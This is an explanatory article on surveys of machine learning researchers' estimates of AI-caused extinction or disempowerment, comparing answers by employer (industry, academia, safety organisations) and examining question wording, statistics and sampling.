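# How estimates of AI risk differ by employer in surveys of machine learning researchers

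## What do these surveys ask, and how do they record a researcher's employer?

Since 2016, several groups have asked machine learning researchers how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Respondents include staff at companies that build AI, universities, and AI safety organisations, which mainly study or try to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Financial interest might lead company staff to understate the danger, since they earn their living from the technology, and staff at safety organisations to overstate it, since their jobs depend on it. An obvious way to check is an employer comparison, which splits the answers by where people work to see whether the groups disagree.

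The surveys use a few designs. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 by emailing authors at leading machine learning venues. Standing panels survey the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of scientists, economists, policy experts from NGOs and technical staff at frontier companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. In a Delphi study, experts rate risks anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts over three rounds. Other, smaller surveys target people who work on AI safety.

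### Incentives in both directions

Company staff have the most obvious reason to give low estimates of AI risk. Their salaries, and often their shares, depend on the company's growth, and a widespread belief that its product might end humanity invites regulation. Most people would also rather not think of their own work as dangerous. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, described one form of this pressure. He wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

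But a company can also gain when people believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. Investors and customers may take the warning as an advertisement, and strict rules can favour the firms that can afford to comply. Coxon evidently expected this reading, since he added that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was one of twelve current and former lab employees in a series of filmed interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. When marketing came up, she went further than Coxon and told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports the exchange.

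Safety organisations are usually accused of exaggerating the risk. Their donors support them because they think the risk is large, so an employee who came to disagree would be arguing against her own job. These organisations also have a reason to give moderate estimates, though people mention it less. They need ministers, journalists and company staff to take them seriously, and an estimate of 80% may hurt their credibility more than an estimate of 10%. Someone who hopes to move to a frontier company, or who needs its permission to study its models, has a further reason for moderation.

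Academics are probably less neutral than they look, because they compete for grants, citations and press coverage. A professor whose group works on AI safety benefits from alarm about extinction, while one who works on fairness or privacy may lose money and attention to it. Either may also take research funding from a company. A few researchers have cited this competition for attention as a reason to decline a survey. In 2024, according to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts asked people who had declined ESPAI why they did so. Only twelve explained, and they were not necessarily academics. Two of them named consequences they wanted to prevent, including advocacy for slowing AI down and a shift of attention from "systemic problems" to "long-term" risks.

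Survey organisers face the same suspicion as respondents. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) discloses that the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI were funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two philanthropic funders that also support work on AI risk. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little to gain from pleasing a funder. It adds that much of the money goes to respondents, at $50 each, to draw in people who don't care about the topic. This reply seems reasonable, although it comes from the organisation under suspicion.

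Every group has a motive to give high estimates of AI risk and a motive to give low ones, so a reader can use incentives to explain almost any pattern in the data. Two distinctions make these explanations somewhat easier to assess.

What people say in public may differ from what they believe. ESPAI's organisers told invitees that they would anonymise the results, so an engineer who shades her answer does almost nothing for her employer's share price or reputation. Anonymity therefore weakens explanations based on posturing, in either direction, much more than it weakens those based on motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely come to believe what suits them. For example, an engineer with valuable shares might sincerely estimate the risk at 1%.

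A job at a company or a safety organisation can change a person's estimate through the pay or through what she learns there. An employer effect is any change in her stated estimate that comes from working for one employer rather than another, whatever the reason. Employer bias is the part of that effect that comes from money, career or loyalty rather than from evidence.

### What a stated probability means

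About half of the people who answered ESPAI's extinction question in 2023 were asked for the probability that future advances in AI lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The rest answered one of two variants, one limited to outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems and the other with a time limit of 100 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint on the 2023 round, that they assigned the versions at random, so that differences between versions reflect the wording rather than the people. Respondents also divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). For that question they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists,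 which is ESPAI's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The word "disempowerment" makes the event broader than many summaries suggest. A respondent who writes 10% may be thinking of everyone dying, or of people surviving but permanently losing control of their affairs. AI Impacts acknowledges that the answers don't show how much probability respondents assign to extinction itself, and adds that some mentioned other kinds of catastrophe in written comments. Definitions vary even more between surveys. The Delphi study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years. A respondent could consistently consider such an outcome likely and extinction very unlikely.

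Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the 2024 round, correctly describes the answers as expert estimates of an unprecedented risk, with no measured frequency behind them. An insurer can calculate the probability of a house fire from how many houses burn down each year, but nobody has a comparable count of civilisations that built machines smarter than themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said in a television interview that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, though he still thought 10% was not unreasonable.

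A respondent who sincerely answers 10% is reporting how likely she thinks the catastrophe is, and she should be willing to give up much more to prevent it than someone who answers 0.01%. But nobody can score their answers, because if the catastrophe never comes, both can claim to have been right. Respondents may also have thought about the question for years or for only a few seconds, since the organisers estimated that the median respondent needed 16 minutes for the whole questionnaire. Grace and colleagues also stress that their respondents are experts in AI, with no known special skill at forecasting.

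The format of a question can greatly affect estimates of existential risk from AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between formats. The low estimates came from people who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that a researcher who writes 5% really means something minuscule. Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also write 10% or much more, which would be a strange way to express a minuscule chance. The organisers also know of only one case in which the effect has appeared.

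This reply mostly answers the concern that people are mistyping tiny numbers. It is weaker against the concern that many respondents have no settled number in mind before they see the question, so that the format partly creates the answer. This problem affects a comparison between employers less than it affects an estimate of the risk itself, provided that both groups answered the same question, because a format that inflates everyone's answers needn't create a gap between the groups. In a comparison across two surveys, different wording could itself create a gap.

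### Median, mean and threshold share

Suppose that five researchers give these probabilities of catastrophe:

1%, 4%, 5%, 10%, 80%

The median is the middle answer when the five answers are sorted, here 5%. The mean is their sum divided by five, which is 20%. The mean is four times the median and higher than four of the five answers, mainly because one person answered 80%.

If the most worried researcher says 30% instead of 80%, the mean halves to 10% and the median stays at 5%. If the original five worked at safety organisations and the revised five at companies, it would be true both that the two groups have the same median and that safety staff give estimates twice as high on average. Medians have a further weakness with data like these, because people favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The median tends to stay at one of those values while opinion on either side of it shifts, and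 when it does move, it can jump straight from 5% to 10%.

A third statistic is the share of respondents at or above some threshold, often 10%. In the example, that share is 40% both before and after the change, because it counts everyone at or above 10% regardless of how high their estimates are. One of the five answered exactly 10%, so the share who gave *more* than 10% is only 20%. Grace and colleagues use both descriptions for the same set of shares, "greater than 10%" in their text and "10% or higher" in the matching figure.

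A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. A person who gave 5% thinks the catastrophe very probably won't happen, so none of these figures is the proportion of researchers who expect one.

### How a survey records an employer

Survey organisers can ask researchers where they work, but the answers depend on the options listed. If the only options are "industry" and "academia", a researcher at a nonprofit has to pick whichever seems closer, though neither is correct.

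Survey teams can also take a researcher's employer from the affiliation on a published paper. ESPAI finds the researchers it invites through their publications, so this information is readily available, but it can be out of date. The 2023 round went out in October to people who had published in 2022, so an affiliation could be up to 21 months old when the researcher responded, and many people change jobs in that time.

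A survey team can also look up where each person works. Grace and colleagues did this for random samples of 369 people who answered and 589 who didn't, to find out who responds. They recorded whether each person worked in industry or academia according to their "best guesses from available public data". The method is sensible, but some of the labels may be wrong.

Panel organisers often recruit by category from the start. The Delphi panel drew on academia, industry, government and civil society, and two of its members came from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A bank is part of industry, but its staff have neither the financial stake in frontier AI nor the inside knowledge of it that people have in mind when they speculate about "industry" researchers. The same is true of many authors at machine learning conferences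 who work for companies that make cars or medical scanners.

Some people fit no category well, whatever the method:

- A professor with a part-time post at a company has two employers. Her paper may list both, and whoever does the coding has to choose.
- A doctoral student may be enrolled at a university while a company pays the stipend and offers the internships. On paper this is academia, but the hopes of a job point elsewhere.
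- An academic may live on grants from a funder who worries about extinction. The university runs the payroll, and the incentive looks much like the one at a safety organisation. Some university centres, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, exist to work on AI safety in the first place.
- Safety teams inside companies are the most awkward case. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, has said that he personally puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. His employer is a frontier company and his job is to reduce risk.

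From here on, safety teams inside companies count as company staff unless a survey classifies them differently. This grouping fits the bias hypothesis, which is about who pays researchers, but the figure for "company staff" can then depend on how many safety researchers happened to answer. Counting safety researchers across all employers is harder still. For a rough upper bound on their number among ESPAI respondents, AI Impacts used the respondents who said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but people with that interest can work for any employer and in any kind of research.

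If researchers are assigned to the wrong employer group at random, the measured gap between groups shrinks. In a hypothetical survey of two equal-sized groups with average risk estimates of 10% and 20%, putting a random fifth of each group in the other would change the averages to 12% and 18%, reducing the gap from ten points to six. Errors in a consistent direction can widen, narrow or reverse the gap, or create one where none exists. For example, if coders count every professor with a company post as industry, and those professors are more worried than their colleagues, the industry average rises because of the classification alone.

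## Do machine learning researchers in industry and academia give different estimates?

Researchers in industry and academia seem to give the same typical estimate. Grace and colleagues report, in appendices to both the preprint and the journal version, that the two groups had the same median on the extinction question in 2023, 5%. Neither appendix gives means, the share of answers reaching any given threshold, or the number of people in each group, and the groups' answers could differ considerably even with the same median. The survey's other figures put some limits on how much they could differ.

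### Three versions of the extinction question

For the 2023 round, the survey team invited researchers who had published at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research, and received 2,778 responses. To keep the questionnaire short, the team asked most questions of only a random subset of respondents, so the number of answers varies a lot by question. Nearly everyone (2,704 people) divided 100 points among the five long-run outcomes of HLMI, and nearly everyone answered one of the three versions of the extinction question.

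| Version of the extinction question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 41% |

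The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. Here it is larger than the mean because most people gave low answers and a minority gave very high ones. The paper leaves it slightly unclear whether these shares include people who answered exactly 10%. The 51% in the second row must include them, because if more than half of that group had answered above 10%, their median would also be above 10%.

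The wording clearly affected the answers. The means for the second and third versions differ by 5.0 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points, calculated from the figures in the table. Of the first two versions, the one about losing control of AI got higher answers than the one about AI advances in general, by 3.2 points on average, with a margin of about 2.3. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than that of extinction from AI advances in general. Perhaps a named cause makes extinction easier to imagine. The 2022 round had the same pattern in a much smaller sample, with means of 15.7% for the general version and 20.5% for the control version.

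The 100-year limit made less difference. It lowered the mean by 1.8 points compared with the general version, which is within the margin of error. Respondents may expect the catastrophe to happen this century if it happens at all, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

Changing a phrase in the question moved the mean by three to five points, although the same kind of people answered. A three-point gap between industry and academia would be about as large as the effect of mentioning control.

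### Industry and academia side by side

Grace and colleagues give the median answer to the HLMI question for each of the five outcomes, by employer and by the region where respondents took their undergraduate degree. The figures are percentages, and the columns don't add up to 100 because each entry is a separate median.

| Outcome of HLMI | Industry | Academia | Asia | North America | Other regions |
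|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| On balance good | 30 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Neutral | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| On balance bad | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Extremely bad | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Industry and academia have the same medians for the neutral outcome and both bad outcomes, but industry's medians are slightly higher for the good outcomes. The industry figure in the bottom row is no lower than the academic one, so the table lacks the most direct sign that company staff play down the danger of their own products. The results fit better with the idea that people who build commercial AI see more of its benefits and are about as worried as everyone else. The table doesn't show whether working in industry made them more hopeful or they were already hopeful when they joined.

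Even the difference in hope may be smaller than it looks. Hardly anyone would type 12.75%, so this median is probably the average of the two middle answers in a group with an even number of people, such as 10.5% and 15%. Many people are likely to answer 10% or 15%, and few are likely to answer anything in between, so a few more respondents on either side might have moved the industry median to 15% or to 10%, the same as academia.

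Grace and colleagues looked for links between respondents' characteristics and their views on when HLMI will arrive and how it will turn out. In the journal version, they report that most characteristics had no statistically significant association with the answers, and they name gender and region as exceptions. They had also collected data on employer, so it was presumably among the characteristics with no significant association. But they describe this check alongside their comparison of 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't responded. If the check used only those 369, it would have detected only a large gap between industry and academia.

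Region seems to matter more than employer on the extinction question. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those with degrees from North America or Europe. But in the table, the group with Asian degrees has the same 5% median as every other group for "extremely bad" outcomes, a very similar question. That group also gave higher estimates for extremely good outcomes and lower ones for "on balance bad". It is strange that the group's estimates were twice as high on only one of the two similar questions, and the preference for round numbers probably explains part of this.

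The Asian and industry figures are also similar for the good outcomes. If industry respondents were more likely than academics to have studied in Asia, region might explain some or all of their apparent optimism. A table that split respondents by both employer and region would show whether it does.

### Other rounds and other surveys

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page on the 2024 round, reports 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, both rounds that covered only NeurIPS and ICML. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for "extremely good" outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and then stayed there. The journal version compares regions on the timing of HLMI in all three rounds, but its employer medians come from 2023.

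Grace and colleagues summarise two surveys by other teams, but only for all participants together, without a split by employer. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and others put the HLMI question to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. The 524 participants gave a median probability of 2% to "extremely bad" outcomes. In the NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022, 36% of 327 researchers who publish on computational linguistics agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Those shares don't give a median probability, since a person who puts the chance at 1% might call it plausible and a person who puts it at 5% might not.

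A 2023 Generation Lab survey of 216 computer science professors found that 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up, and 17% were somewhat or extremely pessimistic. In the same year, 68% of ESPAI respondents thought good outcomes of HLMI were more likely than bad ones. The questions differ enough that the similar shares are only weak evidence of similar views, but they give no sign that professors are unusually pessimistic.

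AI Impacts ran the fourth round of ESPAI in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The team invited authors from the same six venues and analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the mean answer to the general version of the extinction question was 18.3% and the median was 10%, twice the 2023 median. Across all three versions, the 1,489 answers had a mean of 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving 10% or more and 26% giving 25% or more. These figures combine all employers, so they don't show whether the increase came from industry, academia or both.

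"Industry" in ESPAI is a broad category, and researchers at frontier companies may be only a small part of it. These researchers may differ from academics on related questions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than those from frontier labs. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate the size of a gap, and doubting explosive growth isn't the same as giving a low estimate of extinction risk. But if most industry respondents work at other kinds of company, the industry median could easily hide a difference between frontier researchers and academics.

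### How equal medians can hide a difference

ESPAI's results over time show that the median can be a poor measure of changes in opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. A year later, the mean answer to the general extinction question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, while the median doubled.

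Both results fit the preference for round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%. So about a fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably wrote 5%. The median stays at 5% as long as the middle respondent is one of those who wrote 5%, and it jumps to 10% once more than half of respondents give 10% or more.

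This also explains why only one of the three versions of the extinction question had a median of 10%. The shares of researchers who answered 10% or more were 47%, 51% and 41%, so only the second version passed 50%. Across all three versions, the share rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but a reader who saw only the medians would think their estimates had doubled.

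Two small invented groups show what this could mean for an employer comparison:

- Industry: 0%, 1%, 1%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%
- Academia: 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 25%

In this invented example, both groups have a median of 5%, but the industry mean is 4% and the academic mean is 10%. No extreme answer causes this gap. If each group is ranked from least to most worried and the two are paired in order, the academic gives the higher answer in every pair except the middle one. The median depends only on the middle answer, so replacing the industry group with nine people who all say 5% would leave its median unchanged.

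Medians can also exaggerate a difference, and may do so for region. An Asian median of 10% and a European median of 5% could arise if, say, 52% of the Asian group and 48% of the European group gave estimates of 10% or more, or if 70% and 30% did. Without the actual shares, it isn't safe to conclude that region matters a lot and employer doesn't matter at all.

The whole-sample figure limits how far apart the employer groups can be on the extinction question. On the general version, 47% of all respondents gave 10% or more. In a group with a median of 5%, that share can't be above 50%. Suppose a quarter of respondents worked in industry and the rest in academia. If the academic share were 50%, the industry share would have to be 38% for the total to be 47%. If the industry share were 50%, the academic share would have to be 46%. The industry share could therefore be up to 12 points below the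 academic share or up to 4 points above it.

This calculation depends on a guess about how many respondents worked in industry. If only a tenth did, the industry share could be as low as 20%. The calculation also assumes that everyone belongs to one of the two groups and that the employer medians refer to the general version, though the appendix doesn't specify the version. Pooling the three versions hardly changes the result. Equal medians are still more informative here than usual, because the overall share was so close to 50%. They are much less informative for "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI, where the overall share was 38%. If a quarter of respondents worked in industry, the industry share on that question could be anywhere from 2% to 50%.

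None of this tightly limits the difference between the means, which also depends on how far the high answers exceed 10%.

### What size of gap could the survey detect?

Suppose that someone calculated the mean for each group on the general extinction question. How large would the difference have to be before chance became an unlikely explanation? The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two means is

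1.96 × *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *s* is the standard deviation and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. There were 1,321 answers with a standard deviation of 23 points. With a quarter of respondents in industry, the groups have about 330 and 991 members, if the spread is the same in both. The margin is then 1.96 × 23 × √(1/330 + 1/991), or about 2.9 points.

If industry and academic researchers had the same mean estimate, surveys of this size would show a gap of more than 2.9 points only about one time in twenty. This 2.9-point margin assumes that a quarter of respondents work in industry, but it isn't very sensitive to that share. It would be about 2.5 points with equal groups and about 4.1 with only a tenth of respondents in industry. For the share of respondents giving 10% or more, the margin with a quarter in industry is about six percentage points.

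The 2023 round is large enough to detect a big difference. Means of 9% in industry and 18.5% in academia would fit the overall mean of about 16%, and the gap would be more than three times the margin of error. Equal medians don't rule out such a gap, so the means are worth calculating. If the gap were smaller, with true means of 15% and 16.6%, a survey of this size would probably find no significant difference, and readers might wrongly take that as proof that the groups agree.

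Earlier data would be far less useful for this comparison. Only 149 people answered the general version of the question in 2022, so under the same assumptions the margin would have been about eight percentage points, or half of that year's mean.

The anonymised answers to the 2023 survey are public, and AI Impacts released a reanalysis with open-source code in December 2024. If the public file records each person's employer, anyone could replace the assumed quarter with the real share and compare the means directly. The margin of error would still cover only random sampling error, not errors in the employer labels or differences between the people who answered and those who didn't.

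### Is the agreement robust evidence?

Grace and colleagues say that the similarity of the medians across academia and industry, and across questions, surveys and regions, "appears to be robust evidence" that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. This claim about researchers' opinions mostly holds up, though some of these similarities support it much better than others.

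Researchers in industry were less likely than others to answer the survey, so the sample probably has too few of them. But if at least half of each group gave 5% or more, the same is true of any mixture of the two, so correcting the balance couldn't bring that share below half. If the industry median had been 1%, the overall result would have depended on how many industry researchers the survey reached. The agreement between sectors doesn't rule out the possibility that, within each sector, the people who answered were more worried than those who didn't.

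AI Impacts points out that everyone who completed the survey gave two estimates of something like extinction, one on the HLMI question and one on a version of the extinction question. It adds that anyone who puts the risk at 5% within 100 years presumably puts it at 5% or more for all time. The agreement between their answers makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of one question's wording. But the same people answered both questions, so if they were unrepresentative, both sets of estimates were affected.

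The rounds of ESPAI agree with each other, but the same organisation ran them in much the same way, so any flaw in the method could affect them all. Results from other surveys are more mixed. Zhang's 2019 survey used the same question and recruited from two of the same conferences, but the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%, so most of those researchers gave less than 5%. Most participants in the NLP Community Metasurvey disagreed that a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was even plausible this century. Opinion may have changed since 2019, and computational linguists may differ from other AI researchers. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues call their results broadly in line with earlier surveys of experts, but acknowledge that those surveys "differ substantially from each other".

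The claim also depends on what counts as a "nontrivial" risk. In the 2023 ESPAI, a majority of respondents gave a probability of at least 5% on every version of the question. A majority gave at least 10% on only one of the three versions, and on the HLMI question, 38% did. So the 2023 figures support the claim that most respondents in both sectors see a nontrivial risk of human extinction if the threshold is 5%, but not if it is 10%.

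Agreement between industry and academic researchers is weak evidence about the risk itself, because the two groups did not reach their estimates independently. They publish at the same conferences, often trained in the same departments, and follow the same public debate. If that debate exaggerates or understates the danger, both groups are likely to make the same mistake. The survey paper also notes that respondents' answers to many questions are very far apart, which limits how many of them can be close to the truth.

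Agreement between industry and academia would be weak evidence that their estimates are accurate, as the survey's questions about timing show. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when HLMI, which covers every task, will be feasible, and asked others when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. These are nearly the same event, so they expected the dates to be close. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the years were 2042 and 2098. The dates are so far apart that at least one is almost certainly badly wrong, and that would be true even if industry and academia agreed perfectly on both.

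## How much higher are the estimates from AI safety organisations?

In the most recent survey of staff at AI safety organisations, from February 2026, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%. Machine learning authors gave a median of 10% in ESPAI's December 2024 round. The figures come from separate surveys with different questions because ESPAI's comparison of industry and academia has no separate category for safety organisations. The gap is too large to be sampling noise, but it is harder to tell how much of it is related to working at a safety organisation, since two surveys of safety researchers, held nine months apart in 2020 and 2021, had medians of 10% and 30%.

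### The Summit survey of 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential). Before the 2026 event, the organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people answered and agreed to let the organisers publish their responses.

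The Summit attendees' median was 25% and their mean 34.1%. A quarter of them gave 14% or less, a quarter gave 50% or more, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the lower and upper quartiles for machine learning authors in December 2024 as 1% and 25%. A typical attendee would therefore be among the most worried quarter of machine learning authors. At least a quarter of those authors gave 1% or less, but nobody at the Summit did.

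The difference between the means is about 16 points. If the attendees were a random sample of safety researchers, the 95% margin of error would be roughly six points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But about 390 respondents in ESPAI's 2024 round also gave high estimates, of 25% or more. That is more than six times the number of people who answered at the Summit.

The Summit question is broader than ESPAI's because it doesn't mention AI, so an attendee could count a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One wrote that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Most attendees probably had AI mainly in mind, though, since the questionnaire later covered AI timelines.

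The Summit's question also defines disempowerment more broadly, including any permanent disempowerment, whereas ESPAI's includes only disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction. One Summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another refused to count cases where humans' considered preferences still shape what happens. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give very different estimates.

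The published results have no breakdown by employer. The attendees may include funders, academics and staff of frontier companies, so they represent safety organisations only loosely. The organisers compared each person's risk estimate with the year by which that person gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

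How the organisers chose the attendees matters more. In the online discussion of the results, one critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos promoting those ideas, and then polled them. He guessed that the invitees represent about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the event selects for certain views, but thought that many attendees had answered before reading the memos. The organisers also acknowledge a bias from publishing only the answers of people who consented.

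### Bensinger's survey of 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety nonprofit, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) passed the survey on to their colleagues. Forty-four people (about 38%) replied.

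Both questions asked how likely the future was to be worth "drastically less than it could have been". In the first, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the second, it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

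The table compares organisations using the individual answers Bensinger published. It covers the second question and leaves out one person who gave a range.

| Affiliation given | Answers | Median | Mean | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 66%, 98% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 42.5% | 35% | 6%, 50% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15%, 63% |
| FHI | 10 | 15% | 27% | 10%, 56% |
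| OpenAI | 6 | 26% | 21% | 2%, 30% |
| None | 16 | 35% | 45% | 3%, 95% |
| All | 43 | 30% | 40% | 2%, 98% |

The lowest estimate from MIRI was 66%, higher than any from the other four organisations. Among the 27 people who named an affiliation, differences between organisations account for about 61% of the variance in the answers. Without the five people from MIRI, that share falls to 11%. Sorting the remaining 22 at random into groups of the same sizes would produce about 14% on average, so there is no sign that the organisation made any difference outside MIRI.

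This survey is also a rare case in which staff of a frontier company and staff of safety organisations answered the same question in the same month. The six respondents from OpenAI gave a mean estimate of 21%, and the 21 from the other four organisations gave a mean of 42%. Much of this gap, too, is due to MIRI. Without its staff, the other organisations have a mean of 30% and a median of 25%, compared with OpenAI's median of 26%. Six people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and some of them may have recently left OpenAI but still given it as their affiliation. All six worked on long-term AI topics, so their estimates are weak evidence of what the rest of the company thought.

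The wording could cover events far short of extinction. One respondent complained that it might include a future much better than the present, if that future could have been better still. Bensinger later said that he would count the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value as an existential catastrophe, while a stricter definition requires the loss of most of it. One FHI researcher who answered 50% to the second question added that their answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. That difference of about 35 percentage points is larger than the gap between the Summit and ESPAI medians.

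### Why were Bensinger's numbers so high?

Bensinger's results surprised some readers because a similar survey had produced much lower ones. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) mainly wanted to know which kinds of catastrophe researchers found most likely, but they also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. In August 2020 they invited 135 researchers, some independent and the rest from twelve AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 (56%) replied. The median estimate was 10% and the mean 23%. For the next 50 years, the figures were 5% and 12%.

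The median estimate in Clarke and colleagues' survey was a third as high as the median for Bensinger's second question, although it covered a broader event and so should have been at least as high. Clarke and colleagues counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, including deliberate misuse and wars that AI had helped to cause. Bensinger's second question covered only outcomes caused by AI systems that fail to do what their operators intend.

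Readers and organisers of both surveys proposed several explanations:

- MIRI staff made up 19% of Bensinger's respondents who named an affiliation and only 2% of those in the earlier survey. This raised his mean, but removing the MIRI respondents lowers it only from 40% to 35% and leaves the median at 30%. Some of the people who named no affiliation may also have worked at MIRI, but without them too the median is still 26%.
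- The invitation came from someone known to think the risk is high, shortly after he had argued in public that another estimate was too low. Respondents who followed that argument may have anchored on it, or wanted to agree with him.
- The earlier survey used a menu of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.
- The earlier survey reached more organisations, including some where AI is only one concern among several. It was also meant for people who had taken time to form their own view of the risk.

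Random noise may also have contributed to the difference. Nobody in the discussion claimed to have explained all of it, and the published answers allow a proper test only of the explanation about MIRI. The two surveys drew on overlapping organisations, but their medians differ by 20 points, more than the 15-point difference between the Summit and ESPAI's 2024 round.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

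Researchers were comparing groups before most of today's safety organisations existed. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses from about 550 people. Their question about the long-run outcomes of HLMI was much like the one ESPAI later used, and its worst option was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Their definition of HLMI was less demanding than ESPAI's, since HLMI only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

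Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence gave the worst outcome a mean probability of 24%, and participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave it 18%. The mean was 8% among the hundred most cited AI authors and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. Weighting each group by its number of responses gives an average of 22% for the two conference groups and 7% for the other two.

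These groups differ more in outlook than in employer, and none is made up of safety staff. The highest estimate came from people who wanted the field to return to the goal of general AI, so enthusiasm for the technology can evidently go together with worry about it. The vast majority of this group did technical work. The philosophy group often doubted claims of easy progress in AI but still gave a fairly high estimate.

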